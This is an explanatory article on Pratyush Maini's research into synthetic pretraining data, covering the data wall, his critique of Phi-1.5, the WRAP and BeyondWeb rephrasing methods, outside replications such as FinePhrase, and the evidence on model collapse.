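# Pratyush Maini on synthetic data, model collapse and the pretraining data wall

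## What is the data wall, and how did Pratyush Maini come to work on it?

Pratyush Maini is a machine learning researcher who studies the text used to train language models. He argues that a limited supply of human writing goes further if a language model first rewrites it, and much of his experimental work tests that idea. The idea is a response to the "data wall". For years developers have improved language models by training them on more text from the web, but at some point good new text becomes too scarce for collecting more to help much.

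As of April 2026, Maini described himself as a PhD candidate in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, advised by Zico Kolter and Zachary Lipton, and a founding member of the company DatologyAI. His stated goal is to make machine learning systems trustworthy enough to use outside the laboratory. This goal extends beyond the supply of training text, and it helps explain why an early argument of his about synthetic data, or training text produced by a language model, was a complaint about misleading test scores. During an internship at Apple, he developed WRAP, a method of rewriting web pages for training, and he is first author of the paper on BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's later system of the same kind. DatologyAI sells data curation, which involves selecting, cleaning and preparing training text for organizations that build models. The company profits if customers believe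 that better-prepared data can substitute for more data, which is close to what Maini argues.

### How much text a model needs

A language model processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable.

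Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens.

A developer with more computing power can use it to train a model with more parameters or to train on more tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between the two. They found that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens for each parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained to test it. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 trillion tokens, and one twice that size needs about 2.8 trillion.

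Many developers go far beyond this ratio. A smaller model trained on extra text costs less to run than a larger one of similar quality, and for a company with many users, that saving soon outweighs the added cost of less efficient training. Meta trained Llama 3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about ten times the Chinchilla amount of text. This practice, called overtraining, makes the demand for text grow faster than it would under the Chinchilla rule alone.

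### When human text might run out

In its plainest sense, the "data wall" is the point at which developers will have used all the public text that people have written. Most discussions rely on estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, its researchers Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, an 80 percent interval. More overtraining would use up the stock sooner. If developers overtrain by a factor of five, it lasts until 2027; at a factor of 100, which the researchers thought might maximize profit under some assumptions, it would have lasted only until 2025.

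The same group had forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024, and its reasons for changing the date show how uncertain such estimates are. In 2022 it had counted about 10 trillion tokens of good text, roughly half from the web and half from curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments by other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections do. Because the web is so much larger, this raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that a model can benefit from training on the same text several times then raised it by another factor of two to five. A good part of the 300 trillion therefore comes from counting the same text more than once. Without the repeats, those figures give roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

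*AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, gave the same range in September 2025. Training sets for frontier language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, 15 trillion tokens become about 300 trillion in three years, and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs could use up the public stock before 2030. It expected some kinds of data to remain available. Images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves models in ways that matter. Language models can also produce text in bulk. OpenAI's were generating around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Training a model to reason takes very little human text. For R1, DeepSeek generated trillions of tokens of training data from an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers.

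The period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected training text to run out has begun, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether the leading laboratories have run out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets behind several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI. Some prominent researchers maintain that the good text has already been used up, which they call "peak data". Stanford HAI reports their view but still cites the range of 2026 to 2032.

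### Why rereading helps only a little

When training text is scarce, reusing it helps for a while. The first time a model trains on a sentence, correcting its wrong predictions teaches it about the language and the world. After a few passes, it predicts most of the sentence correctly, so its parameters barely change, and what remains to learn is the exact wording, which doesn't help with any other text. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same data were nearly as good as an equal amount of new text, and that the benefit of further passes then dwindled toward nothing.

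Four passes over the data amount to a fourfold increase in usable text, which lasts less than a year and a half if training sets grow 2.7-fold a year.

### Falling returns

"Data wall" can also mean that the web still has plenty of unused text, but adding it does little to improve the model. Maini and DatologyAI mostly have this meaning in mind.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Hoffmann and colleagues described a model's prediction error after training with the formula

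*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *E* the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because language is not fully predictable. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, and α and β are well below one. Each doubling of *D* removes the same fraction of the last term. As that term shrinks, the doubling costs twice as many tokens as the one before and buys a smaller improvement.

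The formula also shows why larger models cannot make up for missing text indefinitely. With *D* fixed, adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. Villalobos and colleagues used this law to estimate what would happen if datasets stopped growing at 300 trillion tokens. Developers could keep enlarging their models and gain the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in well-balanced training compute, after which progress would level off.

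The rest of the reason is quality, which the formula ignores because it treats all tokens as equal. A developer who filters the web takes the clear and informative pages first. The remaining pages are more repetitive and worse written, so a trillion tokens from them teach a model less than the first trillion did. A company can therefore get diminishing returns from new data even when it hasn't used most of the web.

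Maini proposes rewriting documents. This adds no new human knowledge, but it might help a model learn more from each document or salvage pages that a filter would have thrown away. That would directly address falling returns, but it would help against exhaustion only by making the existing text last longer.

### Two ways of making synthetic data

How much synthetic text can help depends on where its content comes from. Suppose someone writes on a boating forum: "dont leave blue tape on gelcoat, mine sat 3 days in the sun and took an hour w a heat gun to get off. green is ok for a week."

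In source rephrasing, a model (the rephraser) takes this post as seed data and rewrites it in another form, such as a question and answer: "How long can masking tape stay on gelcoat? Green tape can stay for a week. Blue tape left in the sun for three days took an hour and a heat gun to remove."

In the generator-driven approach to synthetic data, the model receives only a topic, such as masking a hull before painting, without the post. It then writes from what it learned in training: "Masking tape protects the surrounding surfaces from paint. Choose a tape suited to outdoor use and remove it promptly."

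Both versions are clearly written. The rephrased one keeps a boat owner's experience that may appear nowhere else on the web, and it also keeps the owner's mistake if green tape doesn't last a week. The generated one reads more smoothly but contains less information. Someone also had to think of asking about hulls to produce it, so a developer who wants billions of tokens of such text needs a very long list of topics. Maini's objection to generator-driven data began with one such list.

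### The quarrel over Phi-1.5

In 2023 Microsoft released Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that its developers had trained largely on textbook-like text written by another model. They had chosen 20,000 topics to keep this text varied. Phi-1.5 did remarkably well for its size on tests of common sense and general knowledge. The AI researcher Susan Zhang soon posted examples in which it solved math problems laid out exactly as in a well-known benchmark but made mistakes when the layout changed slightly. She suspected that the training data included the benchmark's questions.

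Maini did not address that dispute. He was troubled that a developer could inflate a model's scores without training it on any test questions, and he ran two experiments to find out what kind of model Phi-1.5 was.

He first measured Phi-1.5's perplexity, or how well it predicted ordinary text, on the Pile, a public collection drawn from many sources. Averaged over those sources, its perplexity was 2.1 times worse than that of OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model of the same size, and 3.5 times worse than that of LLaMA2-7B, which is more than five times as large. Phi-1.5 was competitive only on GitHub and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that had been an important part of its training data. Maini concluded that Phi-1.5 was good at answering questions but was a weak model of language in general.

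Maini granted that the comparison was unfair to Phi-1.5, which had learned from synthetic text, because the Pile is mostly human-written. He replied that it is just as unfair to judge OPT-1.3B by question-answering tests that its training had not prepared it for. He then tried to address the objection by testing Phi-1.5 on synthetic text. He had GPT-4 write 120 unfinished sentences about internet slang, such as "In internet lingo, 'GTG' means", along with their expected endings, in this case "got to go." He scored the models' endings with BLEU, which measures how closely a text's words and phrases match a reference answer. Phi-1.5 scored 0.158, while Falcon-RW-1B, a model of about the same size trained on filtered web pages, scored 0.228.

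The slang test is a limited measurement, with 120 items on a single subject. BLEU is also a crude metric for very short answers. A model that explained "GTG" as "I have to leave" would be right but would score close to zero. The choice of slang also favored a model trained on web text, but that weakness is close to Maini's own point, since he had changed the ranking of two models simply by choosing what to ask them about.

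Phi-1.5's developers had made a corresponding choice of topics for its training data. They wrote that this took a deep understanding of gaps in the model's knowledge, but they published no details of how they had done it. Because the subjects of popular benchmarks are known, a developer can ask a language model for thousands of pages about them, train on those pages, and get a higher score that implies little about other subjects. Maini agreed with the Phi project's slogan, that textbooks are all you need, "if you know which exam you are preparing for." He did not accuse Microsoft of targeting benchmarks on purpose, and thought it might be a side effect of picking topics at all.

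He raised a similar worry about format. Microsoft stressed that it had not separately trained Phi-1.5 to follow instructions, yet in the model's documentation it recommended using Phi-1.5 with questions, chat and code. Maini inferred that the pretraining text already contained a lot of material in those formats. If so, Phi-1.5 had been trained to answer questions all along, while OPT-1.3B had not, and this explained part of the gap between their scores. The inference is reasonable, but nobody outside Microsoft could confirm it without the training data.

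WRAP followed in January 2024 and addresses the complaint about topics. When a model rewrites web pages, the subjects come from whatever people have written about, including slang and boat tape, so nobody has to guess what a model ought to know. The developer still chooses which pages to rewrite, so some guesswork remains, but a broad sample of the web is much harder to tailor to a particular test than a list of 20,000 topics. WRAP does not resolve the complaint about format. Rephrasing web pages as questions and answers gives a model the same kind of practice that Maini had suspected in Phi-1.5, so a higher score on a question-answering benchmark could come from the new format as easily as from anything the model had learned about the world.

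## How does rephrasing web text work, and what does it gain?

Rephrasing gives a web page new wording, so a model that has memorized phrases from the original can still learn from the rewritten version. It can also remove clutter and put the content in a form, such as questions and answers, that is rare on the web but common when people use language models. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) attribute the success of their method, WRAP, to these last two effects, cleaner text and styles closer to those of the tests.

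### Rewriting a page with WRAP

Maini and colleagues started with C4, a public collection of about 170 billion tokens of web text. They worked with pieces of at most 300 tokens, because rewrites of longer passages often left information out. They gave each piece to Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, and asked for a paraphrase. They did not train the model further. A filter then deleted stray openings such as "Here's a paraphrase".

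Each prompt specified one of four styles. "Easy" text used words a toddler would understand, "medium" text resembled Wikipedia, "hard" text was terse and obscure, and the fourth style turned the passage into questions and answers. One published example rephrases a news item about a stock that rose $2.11, or about 11 percent, to close at $21.51. The medium version is a longer, more formal sentence, while the fourth version has questions and answers about the closing price and then the size of the rise.

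Maini and colleagues then mixed real and rephrased text in equal amounts. Rephrased text has few typos and little odd formatting, so a model trained only on it might struggle with what people type.

For their largest experiment, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on half of C4, about 85 billion tokens, and question-and-answer rephrases of that half. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so all the text was used more than once. They trained comparison models of the same size on that half alone and on all of C4.

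### What WRAP gained

On eight tests of general understanding, the model trained on half of C4 plus rephrased versions of that text averaged 49.4%, against 47.4% for the model trained on the same half alone. Training on all of C4 gave 47.3%, so rephrasing half of the collection helped more than adding the other half. On five tests of specialized knowledge, the average scores were 45.5% with rephrasing, 43.1% with half of C4 and 43.5% with all of it.

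Much of the general gain came from one test, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. WRAP raised the score on it from 34.1% to 40.6%, while the average gain on the other seven tests was about 1.4 points. Maini and colleagues suggested that the rephraser, Mistral-7B, had corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the text. If so, the gain on TruthfulQA came mainly from information already in Mistral-7B, not from the new style.

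They also claimed a threefold speed-up, meaning that a model trained with rephrased text needs about a third of the training compute to match one trained without it. The size of the speed-up depends on the measure used. By perplexity on the Pile, the WRAP model did better after 10 billion tokens than the C4 model did after 150 billion, which would be a fifteenfold speed-up. Neither figure includes the compute used for rephrasing.

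The size of the perplexity gain is unclear. Maini and colleagues reported an average improvement on the Pile of more than 10% in the abstract and about 50% in the body of the paper, without explaining the difference. For a model with a perplexity of 20, a 10% improvement would lower it to 18 and a 50% improvement would lower it to 10. They reported the largest gains on scientific papers and on the forum Hacker News, where perplexity fell to nearly a third. The WRAP model did slightly worse on C4 itself, as one would expect, since half its training was on other styles.

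### What rephrasing cost

Maini and colleagues could produce 3 million rephrased tokens an hour on one A100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centers at the time. They estimated that 85 billion tokens would take about 25,000 GPU hours, but at that rate it would take about 28,300. They also estimated that training the 1.3-billion-parameter model would take about 6,000 GPU hours. However, their 64 GPUs together processed half a million tokens a second, so training on 300 billion tokens would take 167 hours, or about 10,700 GPU hours.

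Rephrasing therefore took between two and a half and four times as many GPU hours as training. If WRAP cuts training compute to a third, it saves about 7,100 of those 10,700 hours, so a developer would have to train four such models on the same text to save more time than the rephrasing took. Larger models save more per training run. Maini and colleagues estimated that a model with 13 billion parameters takes 30,000 GPU hours to train, and a threefold speed-up would save 20,000 of them. Their estimate is probably too low, because a model ten times as large needs roughly ten times the computation per token. If training took 100,000 hours, the first run would save more time than the rephrasing took.

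Rephrasing has also become much faster. Maini and colleagues had already found that Qwen-1.8B, a smaller rephraser, worked three times as fast as Mistral-7B with similar results. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, that generated 486 billion tokens of rephrased text in about 14,700 GPU hours. With newer processors and a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the team produced 33 million tokens per GPU hour, eleven times WRAP's rate.

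### BeyondWeb

WRAP's main experiment used one style, while BeyondWeb, which Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) described in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, uses many. Its rephrasers turn some documents into questions and answers, rewrite others in a teacher's tone, and condense or reorganize others so that each token carries more information. The seed data came from a high-quality selection of DCLM, a large public collection of web text.

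To test it, they trained models of three sizes on a mixture of 60% ordinary web text from RedPajama, a lightly filtered public collection, and 40% synthetic text. For comparison, they replaced the synthetic portion with text from other sources: question-and-answer rephrases in the style of WRAP, the generator-driven textbooks and stories of Hugging Face's Cosmopedia, and Nemotron-Synth, which Nvidia made by rephrasing high-quality pages with several prompts. The smallest models trained on a trillion tokens, and the others on 180 billion.

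| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| With WRAP-style questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| With Nemotron-Synth | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

The scores are average accuracies on 14 benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb text needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match RedPajama's final score, and 66.2 billion to match Nemotron-Synth's. DatologyAI advertises these results as speed-ups of 7.7 and 2.7 times, which also leave out the compute used for rephrasing.

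BeyondWeb's 5.3-point lead over WRAP at the largest size combines a better method with better source text, because BeyondWeb rephrased selected DCLM pages and WRAP rephrased plain RedPajama. In a smaller experiment by the same team, seed quality made a difference of only 0.6 points, which suggests that the method accounts for most of the gap. Nemotron-Synth is a fairer comparison because Nvidia also started from high-quality pages, and BeyondWeb leads it by 2.6 points.

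Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because DatologyAI has published neither the BeyondWeb data nor its prompts. The company explains in its *BeyondWeb* post that BeyondWeb is part of the curation platform it sells. The paper includes prompts only for summaries and continuations, two simple methods used as comparisons.

### The data wall test

Maini, Dorna and colleagues also tested whether synthetic text can replace missing web text. They trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of web text without repetition scored 46.2%, and one trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens scored 45.5%. A third was trained on those 10 billion tokens plus 10 billion more that Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, generated by continuing the documents. It also scored 46.2%. With BeyondWeb text, the score was 50.4%. They concluded that carefully designed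 synthetic data can overcome the data wall.

The data shortage in this experiment was very mild. Removing half the real text lowered scores by only 0.7 points, which is unsurprising given just two passes over the rest. BeyondWeb scored 4.2 points higher than all-real text, so a token of it raised these scores more than a token of ordinary web text. Testing how far rephrasing can stretch a truly scarce supply would require removing much more than half the real text.

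At Carnegie Mellon, Yu and Xiong (2025) tested WRAP's Wikipedia-style rephrases in *RePro*. They trained some models for about four passes over a well-filtered set of web pages, and others for about two passes over the same pages plus the rephrases. They scored the models on 22 tasks, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rephrases did not help a model with 1.4 billion parameters (0.283, against 0.286 for real text alone) and hurt one with 2.8 billion (0.340 against 0.354). Yu and Xiong did get gains from their own rephraser, which they had trained to stay faithful to the original. With it, the larger model scored between 0.363 and 0.367. Rephrasing can therefore beat a few rounds of repetition on good text, but a plain request for a paraphrase may not be enough.

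Maini, Dorna and colleagues also acknowledged that Llama-3.1-8B, which had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, may have added facts that the documents did not contain. Any rephraser can do this, and Mistral-7B did so in some of WRAP's published examples. In one, a passage about a Chrysler car broke off while naming the source of a rating, and Mistral-7B filled in "The Car Connection". In another, a burger recipe stopped before the cooking, and Mistral-7B supplied the cooking times. Maini and colleagues had looked for such leakage by measuring how close 1,000 rephrases were in meaning to their originals, and found them very close. But this measure can miss added facts, because a burger recipe with invented cooking times is still very close in meaning to the original.

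### Summaries, rephrasers and variety

Synthetic text might help because it carries more information per token. Maini, Dorna and colleagues tested this by having an 8-billion-parameter model summarize web pages. In the same 20-billion-token setup, training with the summaries added scored 46.7%, close to Cosmopedia's 47.1% and above the 45.5% for repeated web text. Density therefore explains some of the benefit of synthetic text, and perhaps nearly all of Cosmopedia's, but BeyondWeb still scored 3.7 points higher than the summaries.

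The choice of rephraser mattered less than one might expect. When four models were given the same prompt, scores ranged from 48.9% to 49.9%, and the best result came from OLMo-2-7B, the weakest of the four on benchmarks. Size helped, but less so beyond 3 billion parameters. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters gave 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. This fits the idea behind source rephrasing, which is that the facts come from the page and the rephraser only needs to write well.

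These tests also suggest that the unpublished part of the BeyondWeb recipe added between 0.5 and 1.5 points at this small scale, since a single prompt already brought the score to between 48.9% and 49.9%.

BeyondWeb's developers argue that its variety of styles helps later in long training runs. Over a trillion tokens of training, the advantage of WRAP-style text over RedPajama leveled off, while BeyondWeb's kept growing. That fits their explanation but doesn't show that variety was the cause, because the two also differed in seed data. Cosmopedia's advantage leveled off as well, but it has only about 27 billion tokens, so filling 40% of a trillion-token run with it means repeating it about fifteen times. A cleaner experiment would keep the source pages the same and change only the number of styles.

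### An outside test: FinePhrase

Niklaus and colleagues came closer to that kind of control in April 2026, in the study behind Hugging Face's FinePhrase dataset. In most of their experiments, they rephrased about 10 billion tokens, mixed the result with an equal amount of filtered web text, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the mix. They scored it on 12 benchmarks, on a scale that can't be compared with BeyondWeb's percentages. Unrephrased DCLM, the best of the existing datasets they tried, scored 13.8.

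The prompt made a large difference. Rewriting pages as math problems gave 15.3, as tables 14.8, as lists of frequently asked questions 14.5, and as tutorials 14.3. One of Nvidia's prompts, which asks for varied questions and answers, gave 14.6. Wikipedia-style paraphrase gave 13.1, which was below DCLM but above the 11.8 from the original pages.

Niklaus and colleagues also tried two prompts from the BeyondWeb paper, "Continue" and "Summarize", and reported that neither matched DCLM. This result doesn't show how well BeyondWeb works, because the two prompts were the simple methods that Maini, Dorna and colleagues had already outperformed. The actual BeyondWeb recipe remains untested outside the company.

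Seed quality mattered here too, and it mattered more when the real text in the mixture was poor. With good real text, tutorials made from high-quality pages scored 14.3 and those made from low-quality pages scored 13.0. With poor real text, the scores were 13.6 and 9.6. Either good seed pages or good real text was therefore enough to prevent most of the drop in score seen when both were poor.

Niklaus and colleagues agreed with DatologyAI that small rephrasers are good enough, and found that even smaller ones could work. With Google's Gemma 3 models and the math prompt, a rephraser with 1 billion parameters led to a benchmark score of 15.3, and one with 27 billion led to 14.8. More complicated prompts needed about 4 billion. However, model families differed more than in DatologyAI's test. Hugging Face's own SmolLM2 did best, though it was in some ways the sloppiest. Only 57% of the equations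 in its math problems were correct, against 79% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. But SmolLM2's output was far more varied, while Qwen 3 began 7,619 of 10,000 problems in exactly the same way. This result supports the value of variety better than anything in the BeyondWeb paper. It is also odd that a model would learn more from less accurate math, which raises the question of what the benchmarks measure.

### The material or the format

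WRAP's own results support the worry that question-and-answer rephrases raise scores by giving the model practice in the format, as Maini had suspected of Phi-1.5's training text. In a run with 35 billion tokens of C4, question-and-answer rephrases raised the average on general tests from 46.2% to 48.4% and the average on specialized tests from 42.4% to 45.0%. Wikipedia-style rephrases of the same text raised the general average only to 46.7% and lowered the specialized average to 40.8%. The source text and the rephraser were the same, so most of the gain on these tests came from the format. Niklaus and colleagues ranked the two styles in the same order, and Yu and Xiong had gained nothing from the Wikipedia style.

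WRAP's perplexity tests are the best reply to the objection that rephrased text only gives models practice at taking tests. Little of the Pile consists of questions and answers, yet the WRAP model predicted it better than the C4 model did, on the same kind of test that Phi-1.5 had failed. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, at Meta and elsewhere, later found something similar in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They evaluated WRAP-style text by validation loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on 14 parts of the Pile and a set of Wikipedia articles. On large data budgets, models trained on a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Practice at taking tests cannot explain these results, although both studies compared rephrased text with raw or lightly cleaned web text, which is easier to beat than a well-filtered collection.

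BeyondWeb has no such result. It reports accuracy on 14 benchmarks, nearly all of them multiple choice, and no perplexity on any text. Two of its findings count against the idea that format explains the whole gain. A model can pick up an unfamiliar format from examples in the prompt, so if BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama came from format alone, five worked examples should have shrunk it. At 8 billion parameters, the lead was 7.0 points without examples and 7.1 with them. Also, raising the share of natural conversation in ordinary web text from under 4% to 50% increased accuracy by only 0.9 points. Neither finding rules out format as the explanation, because five examples give a model far less practice than billions of tokens do, and conversations on the web don't look much like exam questions.

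The individual scores are more worrying. At the largest size, BeyondWeb led Nemotron-Synth by 7.6 points on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, but by 0.6 on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, BeyondWeb had no lead, although both beat RedPajama by 3.4 points. HellaSwag is probably the closest of the 14 to plain text prediction. FinePhrase showed a similar split. Its table format beat DCLM by 18.7 points on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, but fell behind it on HellaSwag. Niklaus and colleagues warned against mistaking "benchmark-format alignment" for better data in general. DatologyAI could find out whether it has better data or only this alignment by measuring its models' perplexity on the Pile, as Maini did with Phi-1.5.

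## Does training on rephrased text lead to model collapse?

WRAP and BeyondWeb both train one language model on the output of another. Critics of synthetic data warn that repeating this leads to model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of the variety and accuracy of the one before. Experiments with rephrased text have found no such decline as long as real text stays in the training mixture. However, these experiments cover only one generation, so they don't rule out collapse that builds up over many generations.

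### How errors compound

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known account of model collapse. A model learns from a limited sample, which contains few examples of anything rare and misses some rare things. The text it generates contains even fewer rare examples, and the next model learns from that text and adds its own sampling errors. Rare cases disappear in early collapse, and by late collapse the output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. Collapse can be worse if a model is too simple to represent the data or if training fails to find the best parameters.

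Suppose you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable), then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance, a measure of spread, tends to be too small. With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation. After 100 generations, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

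Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes this bias but does not prevent collapse. The variance is then multiplied by a random factor that averages one, but a percentage fall has more effect than an equal percentage rise. For example, a 10% fall and a 10% rise leave 99% of the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

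Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of generations before a model collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so collapse can take a long time. In a model that only learns how often each word occurs, a word that appears once in the original text has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, while a word that appears 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations. A fact that appears on one web page is therefore at much greater risk than common knowledge.

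Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125M, by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles. They gave it passages from the articles, had it generate the next 64 tokens of each, and trained the next model on the results. Performance worsened when they kept none of the original text for later generations, but only slightly when they kept 10%. The later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. The researchers generated text by searching for probable continuations instead of sampling at random, which probably sped up the loss of variety.

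### Replacing data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example, each generation discards all earlier data. Developers don't have to do this, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared it with keeping everything. They used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If each generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is

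*c* × *n*

and if the data accumulate, it is

*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which is always below *c* × π²/6, or about 1.64*c*

Here *c* is the error of the first model, trained on real data. It equals σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), where σ² is the noise in the data, *d* the number of inputs, and *T* the number of data points added in each generation. After 100 generations, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while accumulating it increases the error by less than two-thirds. When added, the second batch makes up half of the accumulated data, the third batch makes up one-third, and so on, so each new batch adds less error than the last.

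In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) calculated how a bell curve's expected variance changes when data accumulates across generations. With 100 samples per generation, it falls by 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third, and settles at about 98% of the original.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, but not when the new stories were added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about the variety of human writing. But a model that generated pictures of faces stopped producing details such as glasses, even with accumulated data.

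Accumulation also requires a larger training run each time. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried drawing a fixed-size sample from the growing pool of real and synthetic data. The results were worse than with full accumulation but better than with replacement, and the error usually leveled off.

Whether an error that levels off counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen at all, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no runaway error if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, but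 they expect models to lose some rare material and don't know how much. These three papers share several authors, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be.

### DatologyAI's argument

In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini and his coauthors describe generator-driven methods as "susceptible to model collapse" because the output inherits the generator's knowledge and biases. *Eating the Rainbow*, an unsigned, undated primer from DatologyAI, goes further, claiming that with rephrasing, the drift that causes collapse "never gets started". Its argument has three premises.

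Rephrased text stays tied to real documents, so unusual subjects stay in the training data, but details are more easily lost. When rewriting the forum post about boat tape, the rephraser can leave out the heat gun or replace an odd but true observation with a common belief. A loose tie to real text is not enough, since Shumailov and colleagues started every passage from a real article and their models still got worse. However, their models had to make up the next 64 tokens, while a rephraser is given the whole passage.

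Another premise is that real text stays in the mixture. It made up half of WRAP's training text and 60% of the text in BeyondWeb's main comparisons. For a set of Arcee AI models, DatologyAI combined over 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion from the web. This premise has the best support, and the primer lists the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues among its sources. But the language models in that paper wrote new stories instead of rephrasing text, and accumulation still prevented runaway error. If keeping real text also protects models trained on generator-driven data, it is no reason to prefer rephrasing.

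The remaining premise is that the process is not recursive. An existing model rephrases the web, a new model trains on the result, and it stops there. That describes the published experiments, but a developer could use the new model to rephrase text for its successor. Using another company's model as the rephraser doesn't necessarily break the loop, because that model may also have trained on synthetic text. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), researchers have done little work on the long-term effects of models training on each other's outputs.

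### Training without real text

Maini and colleagues tested how much real text matters. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models for 150 billion tokens on rephrased versions of 35 billion tokens of C4, with and without the original pages.

| Training text | General tests | Specialized tests |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers plus C4 | 48.4% | 45.0% |
| Questions and answers alone | 48.2% | 43.8% |
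| Wikipedia style plus C4 | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| Wikipedia style alone | 45.8% | 42.7% |

Real text helped in three of the four comparisons. In the exception, the model trained on Wikipedia-style text alone scored higher on specialized tests, 42.7% to 40.8%. That advantage came entirely from PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research, where the model scored 59.4% without real text and 46.2% with it. Real text raised scores on the other four specialized tests by an average of 0.9 points, so the PubMedQA result alone is a poor reason to drop it.

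Perplexity on the Pile showed the harm more clearly. Models trained without real text were much worse at predicting many parts of the Pile, including Hacker News, philosophy papers and old books. Maini and colleagues attributed this to the cleanness of rephrased text, which lacks many of the special characters, tags and styles of real documents. This resembles early collapse, because a single round of rephrasing removed unusual features of the text, and models trained only on the result could not predict those features well. Benchmark scores showed little of this loss because benchmark questions are also cleanly written. Benchmark accuracy, which the BeyondWeb paper uses to measure model quality, is therefore a weak test for early collapse.

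### Rephrased text against textbooks

Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence that rephrasing is safer than writing from scratch. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web and synthetic text, using up to 200 billion tokens. The same Mistral model produced all the synthetic text from the same web crawl, either by rephrasing whole documents or by writing textbooks from only keywords or outlines drawn from those documents.

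Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. Mixtures did better than either kind of synthetic text alone. Results were similar whether rephrased text made up one-third or two-thirds of the mixture, but the share of textbooks mattered much more. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two-thirds stayed behind it.

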